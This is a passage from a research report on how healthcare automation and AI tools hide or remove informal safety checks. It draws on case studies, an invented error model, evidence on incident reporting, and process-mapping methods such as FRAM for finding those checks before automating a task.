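The trial reports partly address this. Lång and colleagues explain that the programme recalls a woman who reports a symptom, such as a lump, if the radiologist cannot safely call her X-ray normal. Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists recalled 169 women in the AI group and 180 in the double-reading group because of symptoms. This small difference could easily be due to chance, so single readers do not seem to have ignored lumps on a large scale.

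In the interim figures, symptoms reported by women accounted for a larger share of recalls when the AI's risk score was low. They accounted for 114 of 440 recalls, or about a quarter, among women with one reader, but only 11 of 416 among those with a score of 10. A low-scoring image shows a radiologist little that would prompt a recall, so the note about a lump may be the best reason to look again.

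Neither report gives the number of women who mentioned a symptom, so nobody can calculate how many notes the readers overlooked. The reports also omit how many of the women recalled for symptoms had cancer, and how word of a symptom gets from the woman to the radiologist. The radiographer's role is an inference from how screening works. If a radiographer forgot to pass on what a woman said, the omission would have affected both groups equally, so the trial would not have detected it.

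The trial's results also leave out useful things that readers found. Radiologists sometimes see enlarged lymph nodes on a breast X-ray, which can be a sign of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Because the trial was about breast cancer, the researchers excluded women who were recalled for this reason and diagnosed with lymphoma, four in the AI group and one in the other. These numbers give no sign that single readers missed more lymphomas. But the results would have looked just as good if they had, because a missed lymphoma would not have counted as an interval breast cancer.

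Some effects may appear only after the trial. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read with AI or without it, so they all kept practising unaided. Once a region adopts the method for everyone, its radiologists lose that practice. The dosimetrists who said they had become slower at planning radiotherapy by hand had been using their software for only nine months. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could also come to rely too heavily on AI.

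Radiologists will find it hardest to stay attentive when reading low-scoring images. They found about one cancer per 5,000 images scoring 1 to 7, so at 50 images an hour a reader could go 100 hours without seeing one. Those images made up about three-quarters of the total but contained only six of the 244 cancers found in the AI group by the interim analysis. Lång and colleagues list letting the software clear low-scoring images without a human reader among the options that others have proposed.

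MASAI did not test that option, so its results do not show that it is safe. The six cancers are a small loss compared with the large saving in work, but it is unclear from the reports whether radiologists found any of them because a woman had mentioned a lump. If nobody reads the low-scoring images, the radiographer can still write the note, but a programme would have to assign someone else to read it.

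## How hidden handoffs form, and when automation still reduces harm

A patient's problem can get lost in much the same way in breast screening, ward pharmacy and appointment booking, though the three have little else in common. A radiographer's note about a lump, a pharmacist's message or a doctor's order can end up where nobody reads it.

| Case | Task automated | Informal check | Where it went | Who knew | How the failure surfaced |
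|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah renewals | Deciding whether to renew a prescription | A clerk notices an early request (inferred) | Perhaps the pharmacist | Nobody warned pharmacists about the dates | No failure reported |
| English online forms | Taking a patient's request | Staff ask what has changed, or hear that a caller sounds ill | The patient | Nobody told patients | A patient's skin cancer got worse |
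| Duke's voice agent | Answering the nurse triage line | A nurse asks about fever | The agent or the patient | Unclear | No outcomes published |
| UCSF overdose | Packing tablets | A technician sees 38½ tablets for one dose | Disappeared, leaving only the bedside nurse | Managers knew they had dropped a check on packing | The patient felt numb, then had a seizure |
| Spokane orders | Delivering orders | None known; the old software blocked invalid orders | An unwatched queue | Cerner, but not the clinicians | Patients asked about missing scans |
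| Pittsburgh order entry | Writing and passing on orders | Doctor and nurse talk at the bedside | Partly disappeared | Bedside staff | Doctors studied the death rate |
| Birmingham prescriptions | Keeping the prescription chart | A pharmacist corrects the chart by hand | A message nobody had to open | Pharmacists | Researchers analysed the messages |
| RadPlan | Drafting radiotherapy plans | Staff compare several plans made by hand | Faded over months | Some of the staff | Staff told researchers; no errors seen |
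| Sepsis Watch | Spotting likely sepsis | Nurses read the chart before phoning | Nurses added it after the launch | At first, only the nurses | A doctor mentioned two patients nobody had phoned about |
| Swedish screening | Most second readings of X-rays | A second reader notices a note about a lump (inferred) | The single reader | Researchers planned the change | No failure found |

Patients were the first to notice the problems at Spokane and UCSF, and a research study found those at Pittsburgh. Routine monitoring does not seem to have detected any of them first.

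In several cases someone knew about the change, as UCSF's managers and Cerner did, but apparently did not know how it affected the people later in the process.

### Five ways a check gets lost or moves

In the simplest case, an informal check disappears. This usually happens when automation removes a step that had a different official purpose, as when the robot took over packing at UCSF. A check can also fade without anyone removing a step. Dosimetrists who used RadPlan could still make three plans by hand, but some stopped.

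A check can also pass to someone who isn't told it is now theirs, such as the UCSF nurse or, perhaps, a pharmacist who receives a Utah renewal. Both had some of the information they needed, but information alone may not be enough. *Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting for Children and Young People*, a 2026 study of children who came to hospital through the emergency department, compared two ways of involving a pharmacist. Errors fell somewhat when a pharmacist had taken a medication history for the doctors, and much further when a pharmacist shared responsibility for writing up the child's medicines. Doctors who had the history often failed to reconcile their orders with it. The study used past records, so the groups of children may have differed in other ways.

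In other cases the check still exists, but the software sends the patient's case to a place nobody watches, so the case never gets checked. The booking staff at Spokane were presumably as careful as before, but they never received the order. The unopened messages at Birmingham and the Utah rule that sends patients with mismatched names to technical support are milder examples.

Online forms and some voice agents shift the judgement of which symptoms matter to the patient. This is probably the hardest of these changes to detect, because hospitals and practices audit what their staff do, and a patient who wrongly decides that a fever isn't worth mentioning leaves no record for them to check.

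Finally, staff take on new unrecorded work around the tool. Staff at the Willow pharmacy counted tablets after the robot had packed them, and a Spokane nurse kept a spreadsheet of appointments. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Nursing Professional Experience*, call this "invisible digital articulation work", building on Allen's research on nurses. Their examples include reconciling information from several systems and filling in records afterwards because the software requires it. They reviewed only 13 sources and present the idea as an interpretation that needs testing. If they are right, automation keeps producing new informal checks, and the next upgrade can remove those too.

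Several cases fit these descriptions badly. The main problem at Pittsburgh was delay, and only the lost conversation at the bedside resembles a missing check. At Spokane the handoff was hidden, but the lost check belonged to the old software, not to a person. Sepsis Watch mainly added checks. The Swedish trial openly replaced a documented check, so it is more useful as a contrast. Most of the cases do fit, but this is expected because the five descriptions came from them. The descriptions would need testing on automation projects that were not chosen with them in mind.

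### An invented example in which errors halve and harm rises

Automation that removes an informal check can still make patients safer if it prevents more harm than the check did.

Suppose staff at a hospital enter 100,000 drug orders a year, and 500 contain a serious error. Pharmacists formally review every order and catch 90% of these errors, which leaves 50. Informal checks, such as a technician noticing an unusual number of tablets, catch 60% of those, so 20 reach patients.

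The hospital then automates ordering and packing. Serious errors fall by half, to 250, and pharmacists still catch 90% of them, leaving 25. But nobody handles the tablets any more, so all 25 reach patients, a quarter more than before automation.

| | Before automation | After, with the same formal check | After, with a weaker formal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Caught by the formal check | 450 | 225 | 200 |
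| Caught informally | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach patients | 20 | 25 | 50 |

The general rule is short. Let E₀ be the number of serious errors before automation and E₁ the number afterwards. Let f be the share that the formal check catches, and i the share of the remainder that informal checks catch. The number of errors that reach patients is then:

Before: E₀ × (1 − f) × (1 − i)

After: E₁ × (1 − f)

The term (1 − f) appears in both lines and cancels out, so fewer errors reach patients only if:

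E₁ ÷ E₀ < 1 − i

At the invented hospital, 1 − i is 0.4, so automation would have to cut serious errors to below 200. It cut them to 250, a ratio of 0.5.

This assumes that the formal check works as well as before, but it may weaken. A pharmacist who trusts the new software may review its orders less closely, and errors may look more plausible on a tidy screen. If pharmacists now catch only 80% of the 250 errors, 50 reach patients, two and a half times the original number. The two formal catch rates no longer cancel, and the limit becomes 0.4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.2. The hospital would have to cut serious errors from 500 to below 100 for fewer to reach patients than before.

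The 60% is a generous figure for informal checks, and nobody knows the true one. An Australian audit suggests it could be much lower. In *What are incident reports telling us?* (2015), Westbrook, Li and colleagues examined 3,291 patient records at two Sydney teaching hospitals and found 539 prescribing errors that were likely to harm the patient. Staff had detected 118 of them, or 22%, through formal and informal checks combined. Even if automation had removed all of that detection, patients would have been better off if it cut such errors by more than 22%. However, the audit could count only errors that got into the record. If a nurse questioned a dose before the doctor wrote it down, the audit would have missed both the error and the check.

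Electronic tools may not achieve even a 22% cut. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* (Colin, Octaviany and colleagues, 2025) combined nine randomised trials and found 15% fewer medication errors than with usual care (95% confidence interval 6% to 23%). That figure excludes three trials with outlying results, and including them raises the reduction to 30%. By the rule above, a 15% reduction offsets the loss of checks that caught no more than 15% of errors. The comparison is rough because some trials may have counted errors after staff had checked for them, so their results would already include the effect of any lost checks. The result for actual harm from drugs was less certain, ranging from a 45% fall to a 10% rise.

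### Why averages and incident reports hide the loss

Managers at the invented hospital would see mostly good news. Errors have halved and the pharmacists' catch rate is steady. Reports of near misses would probably fall as well, because staff now catch 225 errors a year instead of 480. The rise from 20 errors reaching patients to 25 is too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

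An overall error rate can also hide changes in dangerous errors because it counts them together with trivial ones. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022) report a trial at an Australian children's hospital that moved its wards from paper to electronic prescribing in random order. In the first 70 days, the overall error rate barely changed, but errors that could have caused harm needing treatment rose by 62%. A year after the change, the overall rate was 36% lower than on paper, but potentially harmful errors were about as frequent as they had been on paper.

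Actual harm was rare. Reviewers found it in 21 patients during the trial, with no clear difference between paper and software.

Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, followed the hospital, which also used Cerner software, for longer. They looked only at errors that could have caused at least moderate harm. The software's design or the way staff had to use it contributed to 31% of these errors immediately after the launch and 43% four years later. The share rose because the other errors fell by more than half, while the technology-related ones fell only slightly, from about 1.5 to 1.1 per 100 orders, which could be chance.

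The most common cause of the errors was a way of working that didn't exist with paper records. For example, a doctor might forget to refresh the list of a patient's medicines and prescribe without seeing a recent change. When the researchers re-entered the faulty orders five years after the launch, the software offered some protection against only a third of the errors.

Incident reports describe individual events, but hospitals miss many of them. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' own systems had recorded harm that reviewers had already found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the 266 events were missing, and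 for another 16% the answer was unclear. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. At that rate, the invented hospital might record 10 of its 20 errors in one year and 12 or 13 of the 25 in the next, even if every error did harm. The real figure has improved from the inspector general's 2012 study, in which hospitals missed 86% of events, according to TechTarget.

Errors that do no obvious harm almost never get reported. In the Sydney audit, Westbrook and colleagues found that staff had reported only seven of the 539 potentially harmful prescribing errors. Observers also watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses and saw at least one error in 27% of the doses, but nobody reported any of these errors. The hospital with more incident reports had a lower error rate, so a high number of reports may mainly reflect staff's willingness to report.

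Those studies cover errors and harm of every kind, and software problems may be harder still to see. Jabin gives five reasons. Two are that reporting systems expect a single event with visible harm, and that staff who work around a fault also conceal it. The other three concern what people in the organisation can see:

- Automation shows clinicians a result but not how the system produced it or what it filtered out. At Spokane, they saw a message that the order had gone through.
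- Information sits in several systems, so nobody sees all of it. One screen may show an old laboratory result while a newer one waits in another system, and care carries on as normal until the patient gets worse.
- Organisations judge a system by whether they have installed it, whether it keeps running and whether it meets technical standards. Software that keeps running can score well on such measures while it loses orders.

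*Why digital health fails silently* (Jabin, 2026), a companion paper, adds that when software takes over cross-checking, it may become unclear who should verify the information. Newer tools could make reporting harder again. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, warns that AI can produce plausible but clinically wrong output, and that existing safety systems may not capture such errors without changes.

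Staff often know about problems that never appear in a report. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)*, a 2010 study, compared staff interviews with a much more laborious review of patient records. Asked about the benefits and drawbacks of their software, staff described the same types of error that the review found. They spoke of many of these errors as things that "could" or "might" happen, or as other people's near misses.

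### AI note-taking and agents: observation and expectation

AI note-taking tools listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then reviews. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue that documentation work moves to later in the day and to other people rather than disappearing.

Some of their case rests on observation. Early studies found that clinicians who used these tools spent less time on notes. Evaluations found that the notes were generally good but had omissions and structural errors that the clinician had to correct. Clinicians who explained their edits described making judgements about emphasis and completeness.

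The rest is argument, and Preston and colleagues mostly label it that way. They think it "plausible" that a tool could turn a tentative discussion into a definite plan. If a doctor wondered aloud about a referral and the note recorded it as planned, a secretary who wasn't in the room would have to work out what the doctor meant. They also expect clinicians to review notes less carefully as the tool starts to seem reliable, particularly when the hospital bought it to save time. Research on automation bias supports this but does not show how often clinicians become less careful with notes.

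They also point out that clinicians think partly by writing, using the note to organise what they have heard and work towards a diagnosis. A doctor writing up a headache may notice that they forgot to ask about vision. If software writes the note, that informal check could disappear, although a doctor reading the draft might notice the same gap.

Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, similarly found that the benefits of digital systems in nursing were most credible where software removed duplicate entry, transferred data automatically or suited the way a ward already worked. Early projects with AI-drafted discharge summaries in Japan and nursing handovers in Taiwan reported faster documentation. Whether that saves time overall depends on how long nurses spend checking and correcting the drafts. Xie and colleagues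 warn that if nobody assigns this checking, it becomes invisible work for bedside nurses.

Evidence on AI agents is thinner. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 doctors and 14 nurses in Germany. Many looked forward to less paperwork and more time with patients, but they also expected to have to watch the system. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said. Another thought it would be hard to stop thinking about work after a shift while the software was still running. A doctor expected to remain responsible even for decisions the system made.

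These are mostly predictions, because few workplaces use such agents routinely. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers had described agentic AI to them beforehand, which may have shaped their answers. Still, their predictions resemble what researchers saw at Willow and Duke, where staff were already doing unplanned work around simpler tools.

In *Shift-to-Shift Information Transfer*, a 2025 study, a nurse found a digital handover system a useful guide but thought colleagues sometimes "get too comfortable", knowing that everything was written down. This is one person's impression, but it comes from experience with a system already in use.

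### Objections

Defenders of automation can reasonably argue that informal checks are too unreliable to be worth protecting. The Sydney staff missed 78% of the potentially harmful errors, and receptionists who know some patients well may judge others by their accent. An accountable pharmacist or a rule that runs every time may well do better.

But informal checks protect some patients better than others, so automation that removes them can help some patients and harm others. Suppose the invented hospital's 60% catch rate is the average for two equal groups of patients. Staff know the first group well and informally catch 90% of the errors that get past the pharmacists, but they catch only 30% in the second group. Before automation, 2.5 errors a year reach the first group and 17.5 reach the second. Afterwards, 12.5 reach each group, so patients whom staff knew well are five times as likely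 as before to suffer an error, while the others are safer. Some people might accept the rise in total errors from 20 to 25 for the sake of fairness, but a hospital can make that choice only if it knows that the informal check existed.

Human processes lose cases too, as the wait for compression stockings at Spokane shows. A fair comparison needs the loss rates before and after automation, which nobody has for Spokane.

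People and software also lose cases differently. A forgetful clerk loses one request at a time, whereas one faulty menu misdirected thousands of orders. Jabin observes that a shared configuration error can affect many patients before anyone recognises it. Once someone does, a programmer can correct the menu for everyone, but a manager cannot stop every clerk from forgetting. Much of the harm from automated losses therefore depends on how long they go unnoticed.

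Automation doesn't always weaken human checks, either. In the Australian children's hospital trial, Westbrook and colleagues found signs that staff had detected 9.3% of prescribing errors on paper and 17.3% a year after the switch to software. Combined with the 36% fall in errors, this increase implies roughly 40% fewer undetected errors. Some of the increase may only reflect better records of corrections in the software, and the figures include trivial errors. Even so, unlike the invented hospital, this one seems to have gained both fewer errors and more detection.

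The cases in the table are also a biased sample, since disasters attract investigators and authors. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, a 2015 paper on research methods, draws on a review of electronic prescribing for children. Of the 15 studies that measured medication errors, nine found a significant fall, while four found a fall and two a small rise that could have been chance. One study in the review, presumably Pittsburgh's, found a significant rise in deaths. Someone who had read only about Pittsburgh and UCSF would expect harm far more often than these studies found it.

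The published cases are also biased in the other direction. The public knows the details of Spokane's queue because VA has an inspector general who can demand records and publish the results, and many hospitals have no equivalent. Hospitals that introduce software often evaluate it themselves, as Seattle and Stanford did. Published cases can therefore show that hidden handoffs happen, and how, but not how common they are. To find that out, researchers would have to look for lost checks in a random sample of automation projects, including those that everyone considers successful.

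## Mapping the work before automating it

Researchers who study a finished automation project often have to guess which problems staff used to catch, because nobody does the old task any more. Before switching over, an organisation can still watch people do the task and ask them about it. A clinic can learn from problems elsewhere, as Seattle's hospital did from Pittsburgh's, but it can learn what its own clerks notice only by studying their work.

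Standard advice covers part of this. Haque, Kemper and colleagues (2020), in *Health IT Workflow Automation*, a background report for the US government, recommend documenting everyone's role and mapping the current workflow before designing an automated one. They also conclude that the tasks best suited to automation are repetitive and frequent, with clearly defined roles. Handling repeat prescriptions appears to fit this description because the definition of a clerk's role leaves out the informal checks. An organisation could follow this advice and choose a task partly because it can't see what staff add to it. Some of the report's searches were specifically for successful automation, so they were unlikely to find many cases where checks had been lost.

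*Process mapping in healthcare* (Antonacci, Lennox and colleagues, 2021) divides mapping into five phases: preparing, gathering information, drawing the map, analysing it and acting on it. A search for informal checks can follow the same order, but it needs more watching and questioning than ordinary mapping does.

### The official map of a renewal desk

Suppose three clerks at a clinic handle about 80 prescription-renewal requests a day between them. The managers want software to approve the routine requests and give a small team a few weeks to map the work first.

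The team first decides which steps to map. The clinic's written procedure ends when the prescription goes to the pharmacy, but a patient may still not get the medicine, so the team maps the process from the patient's request until the patient has the drug. It leaves out how the pharmacy orders stock because the software won't affect that.

Next, the team draws the official process from the written procedure and the manager's description:

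1. The patient asks for a renewal by phone, online or through the pharmacy.
2. A clerk enters the request in the patient's record.
3. The software confirms that the drug is on the patient's repeat list.
4. The next available doctor signs the prescription.
5. The software sends it to the pharmacy.

Observers who know these steps can recognise anything staff add to them. McMillan (2026), in *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, made a similar comparison at a veterinary hospital. McMillan took the official way of giving drugs by infusion from written procedures, then asked staff anonymously what they did.

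### Watching the desk and asking about it

The team should watch the desk on different shifts, because Monday's requests may involve patients discharged from hospital over the weekend, and the person who covers lunch may do things differently from the regular clerks. The observer writes down each time a clerk looks at something the procedure doesn't mention, hesitates, gets up or speaks to someone. *Coming to Grips*, a study of nurses on a neurological ward, describes how to turn such notes into a map. The researcher labels each action, groups related actions, rewrites them as verbs and works out how they connect.

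Some handoffs happen without anyone speaking. In *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, Stabenow, Jurosch and colleagues (2026) studied how staff at a Munich hospital change surgical dressings, to work out what a future robot assistant would need to do. A published guide lists eight steps, from preparing the materials to throwing away the waste. The researchers observed 28 dressing changes, scanning the packets staff used and pressing keys to record the time of each event.

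The researchers first timed how long each person spoke. This told them little, because the patient and the clinician talked almost constantly while the assistant rarely spoke. They switched to recording requests, waits and handovers of material, and found that many handovers were silent. The assistant stood ready beside the clinician, who reached for the item, so an audio recording would have missed the exchange. Interviewees said assistants ask as few questions as possible to avoid interrupting, but the researchers interviewed only a medical student, a senior doctor and a hygiene expert.

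Observers also need to ask questions, preferably about interruptions, which people remember better than routine. They can ask a clerk what makes them stop, when they last phoned someone about a request, and what a new colleague would get wrong in the first week. A clerk who is asked "What do you check?" may just recite the procedure.

Many mapping projects don't combine watching the work with asking staff about it. *Process mapping in clinical healthcare settings in low-income and lower-middle-income countries* (Boegli, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and found that 17 used only one method of gathering information. In five studies, observers talked informally with staff as they watched, to clear up what they didn't understand.

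### Why watching misses rare checks

A careful observer will still miss most of the checks that staff seldom use. If staff use a check in a fraction f of cases, the chance that a given case does not involve it is 1 − f. The chance that n cases in a row don't involve it is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the check at least once is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a check that clerks use once in 500 requests, an observer who watches 200 requests has this chance of seeing it:

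1 − (499 ÷ 500)²⁰⁰ = 0.33, or 33%

At the hypothetical desk, 200 requests take two and a half days. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 1,500 requests, or nearly 19 working days.

| How often staff use the check | Chance of seeing it in 200 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Over 99% | About 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | About 300 |
| 1 in 500 | 33% | About 1,500 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10% | About 6,000 |

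A check that clerks use once in 500 requests still matters. With 80 requests a day and 250 working days a year, it comes up about 40 times a year.

A desk may also have several rare checks. If it has ten, each used once in 500 requests, an observer who watches 200 requests will probably see about three. Even after 1,500 requests, the chance of having seen all ten is only about 60%. The team should therefore expect its map to be incomplete.

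These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that the observer recognises every check and that checks are spread evenly over time. An observer who recognises only half the checks would have to watch about twice as many requests. If clerks make a check only before long public holidays, when patients might run out of medicine, watching them on ordinary days will not reveal it.

### Keeping a log and tracing odd cases

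Few clinics can spare an observer for 19 days, so the team asks the clerks, who are already at the desk, to log every correction for four weeks, which covers about 1,600 requests. Each entry records what looked odd, whom the clerk told and what happened. Clerks should also log queries that turned out to be nothing, because these delay patients and the clinic needs to know how often. The clinic can then compare this count from before automation with later results.

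Clerks may forget to log a check or not think of it as one. Equipment can sometimes keep a more complete record. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* used a year of logs from 2,044 pumps at a large medical centre in Riyadh. The pumps recorded each attempt to set a dose outside the accepted range, along with cancelled infusions and what the user did after an alert. These records did not depend on anyone's memory, but they covered only what people did on the pump, so they would not include a nurse questioning a prescription before touching it.

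The team also picks a few cases that went strangely and follows each from start to end, including what happened outside the clinic. At the renewal desk, these might be a patient who phoned three times in a week or a bag of medicines that nobody collected. *Exploring interdependencies, vulnerabilities, gaps and bridges in care transitions of patients* takes a similar approach to hospital discharge. It first builds a general model of the process, with a separate study planned to run real patients' cases through it.

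Finally, staff correct the map. Litchfield and colleagues' plan for studying receptionists proposed separate focus groups for receptionists, other practice staff and patients, with six to eight people in each. Later groups would correct drafts based on the earlier ones. Separate groups let receptionists contradict the official account without a manager in the room. It also helps to ask people to find mistakes in the map instead of asking whether it looks right.

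Many projects don't check their process map or don't report doing so. Of the 105 studies that Antonacci and colleagues reviewed, 48% said that staff or outside experts had checked the map, and only 15% involved patients or their representatives. Leaving patients out is a particular weakness when a project is looking for informal checks, since patients were the first to notice the lost orders at Spokane.

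### What the second map adds

The team's second map has the same five official steps, plus six checks that the first map left out:

| When | What the clerk does | Handoff | How the team found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before entering the request | Compares the date with the last prescription and queries an early request | Clerk to nurse | Watching |
| Before entering the request | Looks through hospital letters that nobody has scanned yet | Clerk to doctor, with the letter | Watching on a Monday |
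| While entering the request | Queries a pharmacy's request for every drug on a patient's list, in case the patient has stopped one | Clerk to pharmacy | Asking what makes clerks phone someone |
| Before a doctor signs | Sends the request to a doctor who knows the patient, instead of the next one available | Clerk to chosen doctor | Clerks correcting the map |
| During a call | Notices that a confused caller has already asked for the same drug that week | Clerk to nurse | Three entries in the log |
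| After the prescription has gone | Hears from the pharmacy's driver that a patient isn't answering the door | Driver to clerk, then clerk to nurse | Tracing the uncollected bag |

Software could take over the date check, but it could not read a letter still in a tray, so it might renew a drug the hospital had stopped on Saturday. The driver's remark isn't part of any renewal request, so the software's designers would have no reason to ask about it, and the driver would have nobody to tell if the clinic closed the desk.

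The clinic does not have to keep all six. Sending requests to a familiar doctor may slow them down for little benefit, and the team can weigh that when it scores the risks.

### Swimlanes and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method

A *swimlane diagram* is a flow chart divided into parallel lanes, one for each person or system. Each step sits in the lane of whoever does it, so an arrow between lanes is a handoff. The clinic's official map has no lane for the nurse, but the second map does, with three arrows leading into it from the clerk's lane.

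If the clinic replaces the clerk with software, the team can ask where each arrow into or out of the clerk's lane will go instead. Litchfield and colleagues planned to use a related diagram, the service blueprint, which separates what patients see from the work behind it.

A swimlane diagram shows who does what and in which order, but does not necessarily show what each step depends on. The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, or FRAM, does. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, his own guide to the method, explains that it describes work as a set of *functions*, or activities that produce a result. Each function can have six aspects, shown here for the clerk's task of entering a renewal request:

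| Aspect | Meaning | At the renewal desk |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it works on | A request arrives |
| Output | What it produces | A request ready for a doctor to sign |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | Someone has looked at recent hospital letters |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The patient's record and the clerk's time |
| Control | What guides or supervises it | The written procedure, and the nurse's expectation of hearing about odd requests |
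| Time | How timing affects it | Days since the last prescription |

Two of the clerks' informal checks appear here as a precondition and a time, and the nurse's unspoken reliance on the clerk appears as a control. Hollnagel explicitly counts colleagues' expectations as a form of control. He also points out that filling in only the input and the output produces an ordinary flow chart, which in this case would leave out both checks and the nurse's reliance on the clerk.

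In the method's four stages, the team describes the functions, works out how each might vary, looks at how variations in several functions could combine, and decides how to manage them. For example, a clerk who opens letters slightly late and a doctor who signs slightly faster than usual might each cause no trouble alone, but together they could let through a drug that the hospital had stopped.

Hollnagel requires every output to become an aspect of some other function, and every other aspect to come from another function's output. This rule is especially useful for finding hidden handoffs. In his instant noodle example, the noodles take two to three minutes to soften, but none of the listed steps supplies that figure, so he adds a function for reading the instructions on the lid.

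At the renewal desk, the rule would make the team ask who receives requests the software declines. At Spokane, it would have raised the question of where an order went if the software could not deliver it. But the rule works only if someone lists the undelivered order as a possible output, and the hospital's staff had no reason to do that.

The rule could also make a map grow indefinitely, since every source has its own source. To stop this, Hollnagel lets the team treat anything that stays constant during the task as background and leave it unexplained. The clerks' training could be background on a map of one morning's work, but not on a map of the clinic's first year with the software.

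FRAM takes more skill to use than a swimlane diagram. Hollnagel says his guide should not be used as a recipe, and recommends taking a course or getting help from someone experienced. Sujan, Pickup and de Vos (2022), in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, reflect on five uses of the method and warn that gaps in the guidance can lead to misuse and disappointing results.

The 2010 study *Does the process map influence the outcome of quality improvement work?* compared a step-by-step flow diagram with one that broke the task into a hierarchy. It found that the layout influenced which quality and safety problems healthcare staff perceived, and it suggests considering more than one kind of map. For a single desk, a swimlane diagram of the whole process and a FRAM description of the two or three busiest steps would probably be enough.

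### An intensive care unit before autonomous pumps

An English project used FRAM to study intravenous medication in an intensive care unit before it had any autonomous pumps. Staff wanted to know how such technology might help. According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, the project considered four scenarios with different levels of automation and used two other safety analysis methods alongside FRAM.

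*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team mapped the infusion process in a 20-bed unit. The unit usually had one nurse per patient and used paper prescription charts. Nurses programmed the infusion pumps, which had built-in dose limits. The team of clinicians, safety specialists and IT staff met about once a month from September 2018 to May 2019, and the clinicians took the others through the process on two walks around the unit.

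The finished map had 38 functions, covering how staff ordered, prepared, gave, double-checked, monitored and recorded the drugs, how they dealt with patients and visitors, and what else competed for their attention. Three parts of the work varied most.

The first was ordering. Officially, a doctor writes a prescription and a nurse then gives the drug. In an emergency, a doctor might give the order aloud and write it down afterwards. A nurse might also keep an infusion going when it was about to run out and no doctor was free to renew the order. In both cases, the nurse took on the unwritten job of making sure the doctor wrote the prescription later. If an order lacked details, the nurse decided whether the gap was serious enough to go and find the doctor.

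How nurses gave the drugs also varied, because a patient could be on 10 to 20 infusions at once with too few lines into the body to carry them. Some drugs also cannot share a line. Nurses set an order of priority and kept revising it. They might give a short infusion before a more important long one, run a drug faster than normal, or use a line in poor condition because waiting would be worse.

The unit also required a second nurse to check each infusion and sign for it. In practice, nurses sometimes skipped this check or did it after starting the drug, and they often did it together instead of independently. Its thoroughness depended partly on how uneasy they felt. A nurse who was unsure about a drug could ask for a closer check, and the second nurse could insist on one if a colleague seemed stressed or the patient was very ill. The signatures would look much the same however the check was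 done, so a designer who read only the charts could replace the second nurse with a barcode scan without knowing that this removed the nurses' judgement.

Furniss and colleagues warn, based on the ordering work, that a designer who relied on the official process might build a system that blocks staff from giving any drug without a written prescription, which "could be disastrous in urgent cases". Pittsburgh's registration rule had a similar effect on children who were still on their way to the hospital. Furniss and colleagues also want designers to consider whether barcode systems would restrict nurses too tightly.

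The project's six final recommendations are broader. Developers should design for handovers between clinicians and autonomous systems, allow for differences in how people work, help staff understand what is going on, and consider patients' experience. Hazard analysis should cover the whole clinical pathway, not only the device. Hospitals should train staff to keep their core skills and understand the limits of AI, and consider creating specialist AI roles. Regulators should promote existing good practice and create a joined-up safety framework for AI.

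The mapping covered one unit, and the nurse on the team was the clinician most closely involved. Furniss and colleagues say more people could have contributed and checked the results. They left out ordinary slips, such as giving the wrong drug, to concentrate on how staff adjust to conflicting demands. The map therefore gives little information about how often these adjustments cause harm. The researchers made no changes to the unit, so the study cannot show whether a pump designed from the map would be safer.

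### What staff may hide

Staff may not reveal the practices that matter most. Furniss and colleagues note that staff may feel uncomfortable admitting they give drugs before a prescription exists or use a line that shows early signs of infection. People also tend to follow rules more closely when somebody is watching.

Anonymous questions, as in McMillan's study, can help with this. Putting staff on the mapping team, as the infusion project did, can also help, although the map then favours what those few people know. Managers could promise beforehand not to discipline anyone for what the map reveals, but the team would still have to act if it found that staff were endangering patients.

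### How long a map stays accurate

In slides from a conference talk, Hollnagel (2008) describes some systems as intractable, meaning partly that they change before anyone has finished describing them. This can happen quickly. At the hospital that used RadPlan, dosimetrists were checking less within months. The hospital could still have compared a map of their work from before the launch with what staff were doing later. The clinic could make this comparison by repeating two weeks of the log after the software starts.

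### What mapping costs

Antonacci and colleagues report that clinicians' limited time has made mapping difficult. However, *Optimizing process flow diagrams to guide implementation of a colorectal cancer screening* describes process maps as relatively inexpensive and requiring little time or training. Both can be true, because a map can be drawn in one meeting but may then contain little more than the official process. A detailed map, like the one of Duke's sepsis project, takes far more work.

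The renewal desk falls somewhere in between. Mapping it would take roughly 50 staff hours, including two and a half days of observation, an hour with each clerk, two meetings of six people and two days of drawing. The log would add only 24 minutes if clerks queried 3% of the 1,600 requests and spent half a minute on each entry.

By comparison, Spokane's staff spent more than 1,000 hours reviewing lost orders and carrying them out. Mapping a whole hospital's orders would have taken far longer than mapping one desk, and might not have revealed the queue. But a map could have recorded that the old system blocked invalid orders, which would have given VA a reason to ask what the new system did with them.

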